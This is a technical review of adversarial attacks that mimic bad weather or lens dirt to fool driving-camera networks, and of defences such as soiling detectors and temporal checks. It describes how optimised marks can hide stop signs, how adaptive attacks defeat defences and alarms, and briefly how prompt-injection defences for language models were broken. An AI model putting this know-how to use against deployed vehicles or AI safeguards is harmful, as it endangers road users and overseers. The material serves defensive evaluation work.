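# Defences against adversarial attacks that imitate bad weather or a dirty camera lens

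## How the attacks work and what a fair test of a defence requires

Cars, robots and surveillance systems use neural networks to recognise what their cameras record. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input of such a network so that it errs, for instance by taking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In the best-known attacks, the change is too faint for people to see. In attacks that imitate bad weather or a dirty lens, people can see the change but dismiss it as rain, fog, snow, mud or water drops. A weather-like attack optimises the parameters of simulated rain, fog, snow or haze so that the network errs. A lens-contamination attack uses marks on the lens, or just in front of it, that look like drops, mud or stains.

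Engineers can respond by detecting the dirt, cleaning the image or training the network on dirty images. It is hard to tell whether any of these methods works against a deliberate attacker. Researchers have proposed defences against adversarial attacks for more than a decade, and others have broken many of them soon after publication, often because the original tests used attacks that were not designed to overcome the defence.

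### From the scene to the model's output

A camera lens focuses light onto a sensor, which records a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. An image classifier turns this grid into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. An object detector proposes many boxes in the image, assigns each a confidence, and outputs only the boxes whose confidence passes a threshold. In YOLO, a family of fast detectors common in driving research, the confidence is the estimated probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the estimated probability that the object belongs to the class in question. An attacker can therefore make a stop sign vanish by pushing its confidence below the threshold, without making the detector report something else in its place.

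Falling rain and fog lie between the camera and the objects. Fog hides a distant car more than a near one, and a raindrop in the air crosses different pixels from one frame to the next. Matter on the lens is too close for the camera to focus on, so it appears as a soft blotch that stays at the same pixels while the scene moves. *fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) describes drops and snowflakes near the lens as blurry dots and distinguishes its attack from earlier ones that put the rain at some distance from the camera. Natural dirt on the lens has the same optical effects. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) includes a photograph of a car's back-up camera that mud had covered during off-road driving after rain.

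Two simple image models cover most of this. For haze and stains, the attacked image x' is a blend of the clean image x and a colour c:

x' = (1 − a)x + ac

Here a is the opacity, which lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by pixel. In fog, a grows with distance and c is a pale grey. For a stain, a is a fixed map over the lens. If a pixel has brightness 200 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and a dark stain of brightness 50 covers it with opacity 0.4, the camera records 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140.

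A clear water drop adds hardly any colour of its own. It smears what is behind it, and the usual model is a local blur. Inside the drop, each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours:

x'(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) x(i + u, j + v) / Σ w(u, v), with w(u, v) = exp(−(u² + v²) / 2σ²)

The sums run over small offsets u and v, and a larger σ gives a stronger blur. The image outside the drops is unchanged. The blur destroys fine detail such as edges and lettering, while the blend lowers contrast and shifts colours.

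### The attack as an optimisation

Let G(x, θ) be the image that results when weather or dirt with parameters θ falls on the clean image x. The parameters may be the positions, sizes, colours and opacities of the marks. With f for the model, y for the correct answer and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer, the attacker solves

maximise L(f(G(x, θ)), y) over θ in Θ

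where Θ is the range of parameters that still looks plausible. A sticker has to work on every frame the camera takes, so its designer maximises the sum of the loss over many images with a single θ. The same objective describes attacks that optimise falling rain streaks, drops from a generative model, or snow.

In a small-norm attack, the attacker instead adds a change δ to the whole image and keeps its size, measured by an L-p norm, below a bound ε (Yan and Yin, 2025, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*). With the L-infinity norm, ε limits the largest change in any pixel value and is commonly set to 8/255. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and then pulls it back inside the bound.

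The two kinds of attack differ in how much the attacker can choose and in how far each pixel can move. A small-norm attacker can set each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image separately, while an attacker who places twenty drops of fixed size chooses only forty coordinates. But the stain in the example above moved a pixel by 60 brightness levels, and a small-norm attacker may move it by at most 8. A defence that holds for all changes up to 8/255 is therefore not guaranteed to work against stains or drops, and has to be tested against them.

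Researchers also have no agreed counterpart to ε for dirt. They choose Θ by eye or with an index of visual similarity, so two success rates can differ simply because one team allowed bigger or darker marks.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they see only its outputs. Yan and Yin divide black-box attacks into those that use confidence scores and those that use only the final decision. A transfer attack is made on one model and used on another. Terminology varies, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, classes transfer attacks as "grey-box". The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the model errs. Most researchers count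 only images that the model recognised correctly before the attack, but some do not, and this can change the rate a lot.

### Four attacks at the lens

The simplest of the four is fakeWeather. Marchisio and colleagues based its fixed masks on photographs of rain, snow and hail on lenses. The rain mask has pale grey clusters that thicken towards the bottom corners, the snow mask has single near-white pixels concentrated around the horizon, and the hail mask has clumps of eight pixels. The attacker needs to know only the size of the image and does not optimise the mask or query the model, so fakeWeather is closer to a well-chosen disturbance than to an attack as defined by the formula above. The team tested three networks by applying the masks to 200 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes.

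| Network | Errors on clean test images | Rain mask | Snow mask | Hail mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25.1% | 72% | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-32 | 7.7% | 67% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| CapsNet | 20.2% | 36% | 30% | 63% |

The success rates run from 30% to 82.5%, but they include images that the network would have misclassified without the attack. For CapsNet under snow, the mask seems to add only about ten percentage points to the ordinary error rate. The test was also entirely digital. To use these masks as they stand, an attacker would need access to the system's software or memory to alter the image after the camera has recorded it. Someone with that access could also interfere with the system in many other ways. The masks are made of sharp single pixels, which a drop on a lens would not produce.

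Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, built a patch that an attacker could stick on a camera. It is a piece of transparent film, 0.6 by 0.33 inches, with a few soft oval blotches, and they modelled it with the blend equation. Each blotch fades from its centre to its edge, with opacity falling from 0.4 to 0.04 in the main experiments. The optimiser adjusted the position, radius, slant and colour of eight blotches, a total of 64 numbers. Its loss rewarded patches that hid stop signs from the YOLOv5 detector, penalised damage to the detection of other objects, and kept the colours within what a printer can reproduce. The attack is white-box, and they assume that the attacker has direct access to the lens, for example in the supply chain.

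In the digital test, the average precision for stop signs (a summary of how many signs the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct) fell from 95.17% to 52.7%. The patch also transferred to other detectors. Average precision fell from 94.31% to 54.53% on Faster R-CNN, which the optimiser had never used, and from 81.54% to 57.36% on the older YOLOv2. For the physical test, the team printed the patch, fixed it to a web camera and filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. The detector then missed 42.27% of the stop signs. It missed 20.57% with a patch of randomly placed and coloured blotches, so about half of the effect came without any optimisation.

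That comparison matters for every defence because dirt that nobody has optimised already causes errors, and a defence may remove those errors without removing the ones added by the attacker's optimiser. A filmed screen is also flat and evenly lit, so the experiment is only a step towards a road test. Zolfi and colleagues did fool the driver-assistance system of a real Tesla into showing a red light as green, but they used plain coloured film, not the optimised patch.

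In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) propose a translucent lens sticker printed with a pattern of water drops. They simulate each drop with a blur and a slight fish-eye distortion. To place the drops, they first use Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions on which a classifier's decision most depends. They then try random positions within those regions and keep the ones that lower accuracy most. Grad-CAM needs the model's gradients, so the attack as described is white-box, although the search itself needs only the model's outputs. They use one pattern for all images of a class. The attacker must place the sticker accurately on the lens, and Guesmi and colleagues warn that a misaligned sticker or another type of camera may weaken the effect.

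The headline claim is that only 20 drops reduce the accuracy of VGG-19, a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, by more than 45 points, but the detailed results support this only for the larger drops. Accuracy started at 100%, presumably because the team counted only images that VGG-19 had recognised correctly. With 20 drops, it fell by 41 points to 59% when the drops had a radius of 10 pixels, and by 63 points to 37% when the radius was 15 pixels. The introduction also gives a loss of 61 points without stating the number of drops, which matches the detailed result for 40 drops.

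In one comparison, randomly placed drops lowered the score by 3 points, a mediocre arrangement by 23 and the optimised arrangement by 60. All of these figures come from simulation, including the one for the random drops, which Guesmi and colleagues label "natural rain". They report no trial with a printed sticker on a real lens.

*AdvLensPolluter* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the four, covers the widest range of dirt, with camera patches that look like mud, stains or raindrops. Like the Translucent Patch, it is designed to hide one kind of object, such as stop signs, while leaving others, such as cars, detectable. In digital and physical experiments, the patches lowered detection accuracy for the target objects by over 60%, with little effect on the rest. The attacker again needs access to the camera, at least briefly. Such a selective attack is harder to notice, because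 a driver or monitoring program has little reason to suspect the lens when the system still recognises cars and pedestrians.

### Where a defence can act

Defences fall into three families, according to where they act between the lens and the output. The first is detection, in which a model called a soiling detector marks where matter on the lens blocks or blurs the camera image, so that the system can ignore those areas, warn the driver, or start a wiper or washer. The second is input cleaning, which is any processing meant to remove the disturbance before recognition. It is called deraining when a trained network removes rain. The third family changes how the recognition model is trained. Weather augmentation adds randomly generated weather to the training images, and adversarial training adds examples optimised to fool the model.

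Three teams that designed attacks also suggest defences, but none of them tested their suggestions. Guesmi and colleagues propose training a deraining network so that the classifier's output on a cleaned image matches its output on the clean original. They also propose adversarial training with several models of rain. Marchisio and colleagues suggest adding their masks to the training data. Zolfi and colleagues mention anomaly detection and active checks of the sensor.

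### What an adaptive attacker does

The easiest test of a defence is to pass attacked images made for the undefended model through it and count how many the model now gets right. This is also the least informative test, because the attacker does not know that the defence exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, with knowledge of it, and limited only by the stated threat model (what the attacker knows and may change). Such an attacker optimises against the model and the defence together.

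Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them worked largely by making gradients useless to the attacker, and the team broke six of those completely and one in part. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The designers had already tested nearly all of these against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using tools that were already well known. In many cases the designers had reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without asking what would break their own.

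Both studies concern small-norm attacks, so their numbers don't apply directly to mud or drops, but their methods can be used with the plausible range Θ in place of the norm bound.

**Optimising through the cleaning step.** Suppose a cleaning function g processes the image before it reaches the model f. The attacker treats the two as one model and maximises L(f(g(G(x, θ))), y). If g is a neural network, as in deraining, the attacker can normally compute gradients through it just as through f. Tramèr and colleagues advise including every component of the defence in the attack this way, especially preprocessing. The resulting dirt still fools the model after cleaning.

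Some defences contain a rounding step or another operation whose gradient is zero or undefined, which stalls gradient-based attacks. Athalye and colleagues run such a step normally in the forward direction but replace it with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. They used this method against a defence that recodes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, and its accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 50% under its designers' own attack. If the step returns an image close to its input, the simplest approximation is to compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. This suits mild denoising better than deraining, because a deraining network should change a rainy image considerably. However, the true gradient of a deraining network is usually available, so the approximation is usually unnecessary there.

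Gradients can also be missing from the attacker's own image model, because a drop's position has no gradient when it is given in whole pixels. Zolfi and colleagues solved this by describing positions as continuous shifts of the pattern, and Guesmi and colleagues used random search. If the attacker cannot optimise the simulated weather properly, the evaluation will make the defence look stronger than it is, just as it would if the attack did not take the defence into account.

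**Averaging over randomness.** A defence may resize or pad the image at random, so that an attack tuned to one random draw fails on the next. The attacker's answer is to estimate the gradient of the average:

∇ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ L(f_r(x), y), over n random draws r

One such defence was published with the claim that an attack over the full range of random patterns was computationally impossible. The strongest attack in its original tests left the model with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging over the patterns. An attacker who puts a sticker on a lens can also use an optimiser to average over variations in position and light, since a real sticker will sit slightly off its intended position and under changing light.

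An attacker facing a detector has two aims, to make the model err and to avoid detection. Both can be combined in one objective, the model's loss plus the detector's score multiplied by a weight λ of the appropriate sign. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains that this can fail even when a successful attack exists, because a badly chosen λ makes the optimiser pursue only one aim. It may, for example, produce an image that escapes detection but that the model still classifies correctly. The paper's method therefore works on one aim at a time and chooses each step so that it does not undo progress on the other. The designers of one detector had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time; the new method succeeded 100% of the time under the same bound.

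They also fixed the detector's false-alarm rate, at 5% for the main comparison, before counting successes. Otherwise, a detector that rejects nearly everything can look excellent, even though a soiling detector that stopped a car in every drizzle would be of little use.

For the third family, training, an adaptive attack needs no special technique. The attacker reruns the whole optimisation on the newly trained model. Testing the new model on images made against the old one is only a transfer test, and good results there do not rule out weak spots in the new model. The strength of the attack used in training also matters. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences whose designers had combined them with adversarial training were often less robust than adversarial training alone, and they give weak attacks during training as a reason.

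Athalye and colleagues list signs that an evaluation has gone wrong. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, and random sampling should not find errors where the optimiser finds none. The attack's success rate should rise as the bound grows, and reach 100% when there is no bound. The same checks apply to lens attacks. If random drops do more harm than optimised ones, the optimiser is not working properly. No model can recognise anything through a fully opaque lens, so if the success rate levels off below 100% as the opacity rises to 1, the attack is too weak.

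### What evaluations of 2025 and 2026 add

Recent work gives little reason to relax these demands. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks keep breaking new defences. Adversarial training is among the few defences that hold up, but its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack. This matters for attacks that imitate weather and dirt, because most adversarial training in the literature uses small-norm changes.

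Other papers criticise the tests themselves. Standard attack suites stop as soon as the model's top answer is wrong. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with defences that exploit this by adding a dummy class, an extra output for attacked images. The suite counts the dummy class as a wrong answer and stops, although the defender is unharmed, so it overestimates robustness. A team that tests a camera defence with a ready-made suite runs a similar risk if the suite's objective does not match what counts as failure on the road. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks also get past leading defences that process a model's outputs to hinder black-box attackers, and describes adaptive black-box attacks as largely underexplored.

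Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests a version of that claim with a benchmark in which language models try to break published image defences. For each defence, the language model must produce 1,000 altered images within a stated bound, and the benchmark records how much accuracy the defence retains. If automated attackers were cheap to run, researchers would have one less excuse for weak evaluations, though the benchmark's bounded changes to images again differ from mud on a lens.

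The other large body of evidence comes from text attacks on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports full or substantial breaks of 12 well-known defences and describes the evaluation of such defences as worse than that of image defences ten years earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers 24 combinations of eight defences and three attack methods. The adaptive version of the attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of them. In the other eight it did worse, apparently because attacks optimised on the undefended model sometimes worked better than those optimised against the defence. The strength of an adaptive attack therefore depends on its optimiser, and a single adaptive result is not an upper limit on what an attacker can do. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended running several attacks and counting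 an image as safe only if the model withstands all of them, a remedy that suits cameras equally well.

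## Detecting a dirty or blocked lens

Engineers built soiling detectors to handle mud and rain, not attacks. Parking and other low-speed functions rely on wide-angle cameras mounted outside the car, where the tyres spray them with dirt. The best-documented detectors for these cameras come from the car-parts supplier Valeo, whose researchers tested them on natural dirt.

### What the car does with the output

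*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) lists three uses for a soiling detector. One is to start a cleaning system, which in this paper sprays warm water on the lens. False alarms waste water from a tank that has to be refilled.

The car can also rely less on the camera. With a map of the dirt, it can lower its confidence in the soiled region and keep using the rest of the image, rather than switching off every vision function at any sign of dirt. Uřičář and colleagues caution that a neural network's output at one place can depend on the whole image, whereas many older vision algorithms work on small neighbourhoods of pixels. A mark in one corner may therefore cause errors in a region that the map shows as clean. Uřičář and colleagues knew of no study of how neural networks behave under partial soiling.

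The third use is to choose an image restoration method that suits the type of dirt. In cars that only assist a driver, the detector mainly warns the driver that the cameras have become less reliable. A self-driving car must also correct the problem.

### SoilingNet and the WoodScape labels

SoilingNet distinguishes two kinds of soiling by their effect on the image. Opaque soiling completely hides what is behind it, while transparent soiling blurs or deforms the scene but lets its colours through. Water in the recordings was often opaque by this definition. Annotators outlined the dirt with coarse polygons, which the team converted into labels for whole images or square tiles. The team collected 76,448 images by taking every tenth frame of short videos, and used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

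The network has one encoder and three decoders. The encoder is a small convolutional network that turns the image into feature maps, which all three decoders take as input. One decoder detects objects, another assigns a class to every pixel, and the third detects soiling. The soiling decoder has only two convolutional layers and an output layer, so it adds little computation.

The near-perfect results on whole images may come partly from testing on images used in training. After training on all four cameras, the network classified 29,333 of 29,354 clean images correctly and made hardly any errors on dirty ones. However, these results cover about 64,000 images, while the stated test set has 15,291, and the number of clean images exactly matches the number in the training and test sets combined. A separate comparison of training methods, also on whole images, gives detection rates of only 52%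 to 58%, with false-alarm rates of 14% to 16%. When trained on the front and rear cameras but tested on all four, the network classified 30% of clean images as soiled.

The results for tiles of 64 by 64 pixels are more believable. Recall, the share of soiled tiles that the detector found, was at least 98.9% for every camera. Precision, the share of flagged tiles that were soiled, ranged from 59% to 71%. About four in ten of the tiles flagged for the front camera were false alarms.

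*WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) released 5,000 of the annotated images as part of a larger driving dataset. Its baseline detector scored 84.5% on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels in both the prediction and the ground truth by the number in either. If an image contains both kinds of soiling and the detector reports only one, the score for that image is 50%.

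Most later work relies on this release, which has serious faults. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that it usually contains seven or eight consecutive frames of each scene, and that the official split puts frames from the same scene into both the training and the test set, so a network can score well by memorising the scene and its dirt. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong annotations, 519 with ambiguous ones and about 1,375 with inconsistent classes. Together these make up about half of the release if the groups do not overlap.

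Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each sequence together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. They trained nine standard segmentation networks, which classified between 91.2% and 94.0% of pixels correctly. These are probably the most trustworthy figures for natural dirt, although the team did not correct the annotations in the test set.

### Estimating how much of each tile is covered

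A detector that gives each image tile only its most common class can overlook a lot of dirt. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile scored 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent. Such a detector would label this tile clean, although the scores for dirt add up to 53%. The paper's network instead estimates how much of the tile each class covers.

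The design again uses a small shared encoder. Das and colleagues first trained it for object detection and segmentation, then froze it and trained a soiling decoder on top. This decoder is about ten times faster than one that labels every pixel. They used 105,987 video frames sampled half a second apart. They don't mention keeping each recording within one part of the split, so Beránek and colleagues' objection may apply here too.

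The measure is the root-mean-square error, which gives the typical size of an error and weights large errors more heavily. It was 0.107 for the clean share and between 0.095 and 0.102 for the three kinds of soiling, so a typical estimate for a tile is wrong by about ten percentage points. The team also tested ordinary classification on a grid of four by four tiles per image:

| True class of the tile | Classified correctly | Classified as clean |
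|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91% | 91% |
| Transparent | 58% | 1.5% |
| Semi-transparent | 70% | 1.1% |
| Opaque | 89% | 0.6% |

The detector often confuses one kind of dirt with another, but it misclassifies fewer than 1% of soiled tiles as clean. Its weakness is false alarms, which affect 9% of clean tiles. It often misclassifies clouds and sun glare as opaque soiling.

The detector classified 87.4% of tiles correctly across all classes. Beránek and colleagues compare this with their own 94.0% and conclude that segmentation works better, though they concede that the two results come from different sets of images. They also take "4×4" to be the tile size in pixels. If it were, the roughly 187,000 test tiles would contain about as many pixels as three one-megapixel images.

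### Generated dirt as training data

Images taken through a dirty lens are hard to collect, because someone has to soil the lens, drive around and repeat the process. In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) generated them with CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that learns to translate between unpaired sets of clean and soiled images. In a GAN, one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Because CycleGAN alters the whole picture, the team used a separate network to find the generated dirt, softened the edges of the resulting mask, and blended only the dirt into the clean original.

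This simple pipeline works better for opaque dirt than for water. A second method, DirtyGAN, first generates the shape of the dirt. It uses an autoencoder to compress real soiling masks into short lists of numbers, then mixes pairs of these lists to make new masks. The GAN then changes only the area inside the mask.

To test the benefit of generated dirt, Uřičář and colleagues trained a soiling detector on four sets of images and tested each version on 2,000 real soiled images. The detector scored 73.95% when trained on 8,000 real images, 78.20% when that set was doubled with flipped and contrast-adjusted copies, and 91.71% when it was doubled with images of generated dirt instead. Trained on generated images alone, it scored only 47.41%. The team calls the measure accuracy but also labels it mean intersection over union, a stricter measure of overlap, so it is unclear how good the scores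 are in absolute terms. The comparison suggests that generated dirt adds useful variety but cannot replace real dirt.

Newer datasets also rely largely on simulation. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies 12 kinds of camera degradation at five severity levels to ten clean driving clips, producing 600 degraded clips, each with a sensor-health index. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) transfers WoodScape's soiling shapes to another driving dataset but fills them with a blurred version of the scene, so opaque mud becomes a translucent haze. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) provides real pairs of images, taken with and without dirt, raindrops, muddy water or particles on a pane of glass, but is intended for removing the marks. Engineers can use these datasets to test a detector on a wider range of dirt, but none of the marks were optimised to fool a recognition model.

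### Detectors in use

Nvidia supplies a detector called ClearSightNet with its driving software. According to Bajpayee in *DRIVE Labs*, it marks two types of region. Occluded regions contain no usable information, because mud, dust or snow covers them or the sun has saturated the pixels. Regions of reduced visibility are those where heavy rain, drops, glare or fog impairs the view. The network outputs the percentage of the image that each type affects. The car can use these percentages to keep its autonomous functions off, ask the driver to clean the lens, or adjust its confidence in the camera's output. The network processes a frame in 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds on Nvidia's Xavier car computer. Bajpayee gives no accuracy figures and no percentage at which a car should react.

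Natural conditions alone may be enough to defeat a deployed detector. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating the "degradation detection" system in 3.2 million Teslas, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA is concerned that the system failed to detect glare, dust and other airborne obstructions, or alerted the driver only immediately before a crash. It has reports of nine incidents that may be linked to the problem, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's own analysis, an updated version of the system might have affected three of them. The investigation is still open, and no attacker was involved in these cases.

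### How much of the image twenty drops cover

The published details of the AdvRain attack, which simulates a sticker printed with water drops, allow a rough comparison with a soiling alarm. Guesmi and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels. If each drop is a disc with a radius of 10 pixels, it covers π × 10² ≈ 314 pixels, and twenty drops cover at most 6,283 pixels, or 12.5% of the image. With a radius of 15 pixels, twenty drops cover at most 14,137 pixels, or 28.2%. Any overlap between drops lowers these figures.

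The same calculation for their other settings shows how closely the damage follows the covered area. The accuracy is that of the VGG-19 classifier, which started at 100%:

| Optimised drops | Radius in pixels | Largest possible coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.3% | 76% |
| 20 | 10 | 12.5% | 59% |
| 10 | 15 | 14.1% | 57% |
| 30 | 10 | 18.8% | 46% |
| 40 | 10 | 25.0% | 39% |
| 20 | 15 | 28.2% | 37% |

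Whether a detector would raise an alarm at these levels depends on its threshold, which few publications state. According to Das and colleagues, systems with earlier tile-based detectors started cleaning the lens when most tiles belonged to a class other than clean. On a four-by-four grid, that means at least nine of the sixteen tiles.

Each tile of a 224 by 224 image has 3,136 pixels. If the drops all belong to one soiling class, they must cover more than half of a tile, which is more than 1,568 pixels, before the tile is flagged as soiled. This takes five of the smaller drops, so twenty can get at most four tiles flagged. Twenty of the larger drops have just enough area for nine tiles, but only if almost no pixels are wasted, which is practically impossible with round drops.

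The rule cannot trigger unless at least about 28% of the whole image is covered (nine sixteenths times one half). An attacker who spreads the marks evenly could cover almost half of the image without triggering it. Twenty of the smaller drops cause harm while covering less than half of that 28% minimum.

This calculation assumes a detector that measures coverage perfectly. A real detection network might respond more or less strongly to such drops, and Guesmi and colleagues did not test one. A finer grid would help locate single drops, but a majority rule would still not flag them if most tiles stayed clean.

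### Where to set the alarm

An engineer could make the alarm more sensitive by requiring fewer soiled tiles. The price follows from the 9% of clean tiles that the detector of Das and colleagues flags by mistake. If errors in the sixteen tiles were independent, the false alarms would be as follows:

| Soiled tiles needed for an alarm | False alarms on clean frames | Fewest small drops that could trigger it |
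|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 5 |
| 2 | 43% | 10 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 |
| 5 | 1% | 25 |
| 9 | about 2 in a million | 45 |

The errors are not really independent, since a bank of cloud affects several neighbouring tiles at once. False alarms would therefore be rarer than in the table at the most sensitive setting, and more common at the least sensitive ones. A system could also wait for several soiled frames in a row before raising an alarm, but a cloud may stay in view for a long time. Even an alarm that reacts to a single tile would miss an attacker who places no more than four small drops in each tile.

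Estimates of coverage allow a better rule, such as raising an alarm whenever dirt covers more than 10% of the image. This alarm should catch the twenty small drops if the detector recognises them as dirt, but it would also go off in ordinary rain. Guesmi and colleagues found that randomly placed drops were almost harmless compared with optimised ones. If the images in that comparison had similar numbers of drops, as seems likely, no coverage threshold can separate the two patterns. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also stop the car in harmless rain.

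The best threshold also depends on what the alarm does. A wash uses only a little water, so it can start at a low level of dirt, but handing control back to the driver needs stronger evidence. Washing will not remove a firmly attached sticker, so the system needs another response if the alarm continues after a wash. The form of the warning matters too. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned Tesla's degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites the news site Electrek.

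### Why good results on natural dirt do not establish security

Accuracy on natural dirt is an average over the places where mud and water happen to land, but an attacker can choose the place where a small mark does the most harm. *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination* (2026) reports that even without optimisation, mud near the centre of the image significantly affects object detectors, in addition to the effect of total coverage. Despite its title, the study used simulated mud. A dirt detector that reports only the percentage of the image that is soiled discards the dirt's position. It could give more weight to tiles that contain a road sign or a pedestrian, but the car may not know where these are if the attack has hidden them.

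Attackers also choose how faint the marks are. The blotches of the Translucent Patch are almost transparent at their edges. A soiling detector learns from polygons that annotators drew around dirt they could see, so any faint film they missed was labelled as clean. TiledSoilingNet's low rate of missed tiles therefore applies to dirt that was visible enough to annotate, and may not hold for fainter marks.

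The soiling detector is also a neural network, so an attacker can optimise against it too. In SoilingNet and TiledSoilingNet, it shares its encoder with the object detector. A white-box attacker can therefore compute gradients for both outputs in one pass and look for marks that hide a stop sign while keeping the soiling output low. These two aims may conflict, because marks strong enough to disturb the shared features may also raise the soiling output, but only testing could show how much protection this gives.

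Research on surveillance camera tampering, such as *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), assumes that someone interferes with the lens on purpose. But a lens-contamination attacker wants to leave most of the picture usable, unlike someone who covers the lens to blind the camera.

### The missing test

Nobody appears to have published a test of a soiling detector against an adaptive attacker. The Valeo group has worked on both soiling detection and adversarial attacks. Ravi Kumar's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, includes soiling segmentation among its tasks and lists a paper on white-box and black-box attacks against the group's multi-task perception model.

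In an adaptive test, the attacker would look for one set of marks θ that works on a whole series of frames without setting off the alarm:

maximise Σ L(f(G(x_t, θ)), y_t) over θ in Θ, subject to s(G(x_t, θ)) < τ for every frame t

Here s is the detector's soiling score and τ is the alarm threshold; the other symbols are defined as before. The testers would have to fix τ in advance, using clean frames and frames with ordinary rain from recordings not used to develop the detector.

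The testers should then compare natural dirt, randomly placed marks, marks optimised against the recognition model alone, and marks optimised against both that model and the detector, all with similar coverage. They should measure the share of frames on which the recognition model errs and the detector raises no alarm, at several values of τ. If marks optimised against both networks succeed no more often than random ones, either the detector gives real protection or the optimiser is too weak, so the testers should try several optimisers. They would then have to print the most successful patterns and film them through a real lens.

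DirtyGAN could supply realistic marks for such a test. Its autoencoder represents each mask as a short list of numbers, which an attacker could optimise while keeping the shape close to that of real dirt. The test should also include an attacker who instead tries to trigger the alarm with faint marks, forcing the car to wash its lenses repeatedly or hand back control. Ordinary mud can do this too, but an optimised mark might do it while the lens looks clean to the driver.

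## Checking the image against time and other sensors

Most soiling detectors examine one frame at a time. A car also has earlier frames, instruments that measure its own motion, and often other cameras, radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A mark that looks harmless in a single image may be inconsistent with data from one of these sources.

### Marks that stay still while the scene moves

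Dried mud on the lens stays at the same pixels as the car drives. Ravi Kumar points out that bad weather varies much more from frame to frame, and that detectors could use this difference. It should also help them detect small marks. According to the patent *Camera blockage detection for autonomous driving systems*, blur tests on single images may miss a blockage that covers only a small part of the view.

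Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2008), in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems*, built a two-step detector on this cue. The first step adds up the changes at each pixel over many frames. In its simplest form, the sum is

D(i, j) = Σ |x_t(i, j) − x_{t−1}(i, j)|

and pixels with a low total form the static region. The car's own bonnet is static too, so the second step looks at edges. It uses a wavelet decomposition, which splits an image into coarse structure and successively finer detail. A sharp edge appears at every level, while a blurred edge fades at the finest ones. Dirt on the lens is out of focus, so a static region with blurred edges counts as contamination.

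When the car stands still, the whole scene is static, so the first step finds nothing useful. If someone soils the lens overnight, the check cannot work until the car moves. Running water causes the opposite problem because it moves across the lens. Uřičář and colleagues class water and foam as dynamic soiling for this reason.

Faint marks matter most for attacks. Under the blend model from the first section, the colour of a stain cancels out when one frame is subtracted from the next:

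x'_t − x'_{t−1} = (1 − a)(x_t − x_{t−1})

An opaque mark on the lens blocks all change between frames in the pixels it covers. The Translucent Patch uses blotches with opacities from 0.04 to 0.4, which let through 60% to 96% of that change. Clear sky or smooth road seen through a clean lens can easily change less than a scene behind these blotches, so a threshold low enough to avoid flagging the sky will miss the blotches.

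Longer observation could help, because a fixed stain also shifts a pixel's average brightness. If the average is 120 on a clean lens, a stain of brightness 50 and opacity 0.04 lowers it by 0.04 × (120 − 50) = 2.8 levels. If the scene varies with a standard deviation of 50 levels, the average of 10,000 unrelated frames is accurate to about 0.5 levels. Collecting those frames at one every five seconds takes about 14 hours of driving. The car would also need a stored average from a clean lens, corrected for changes in light. An attacker in the supply chain could attach the film before the car records that average.

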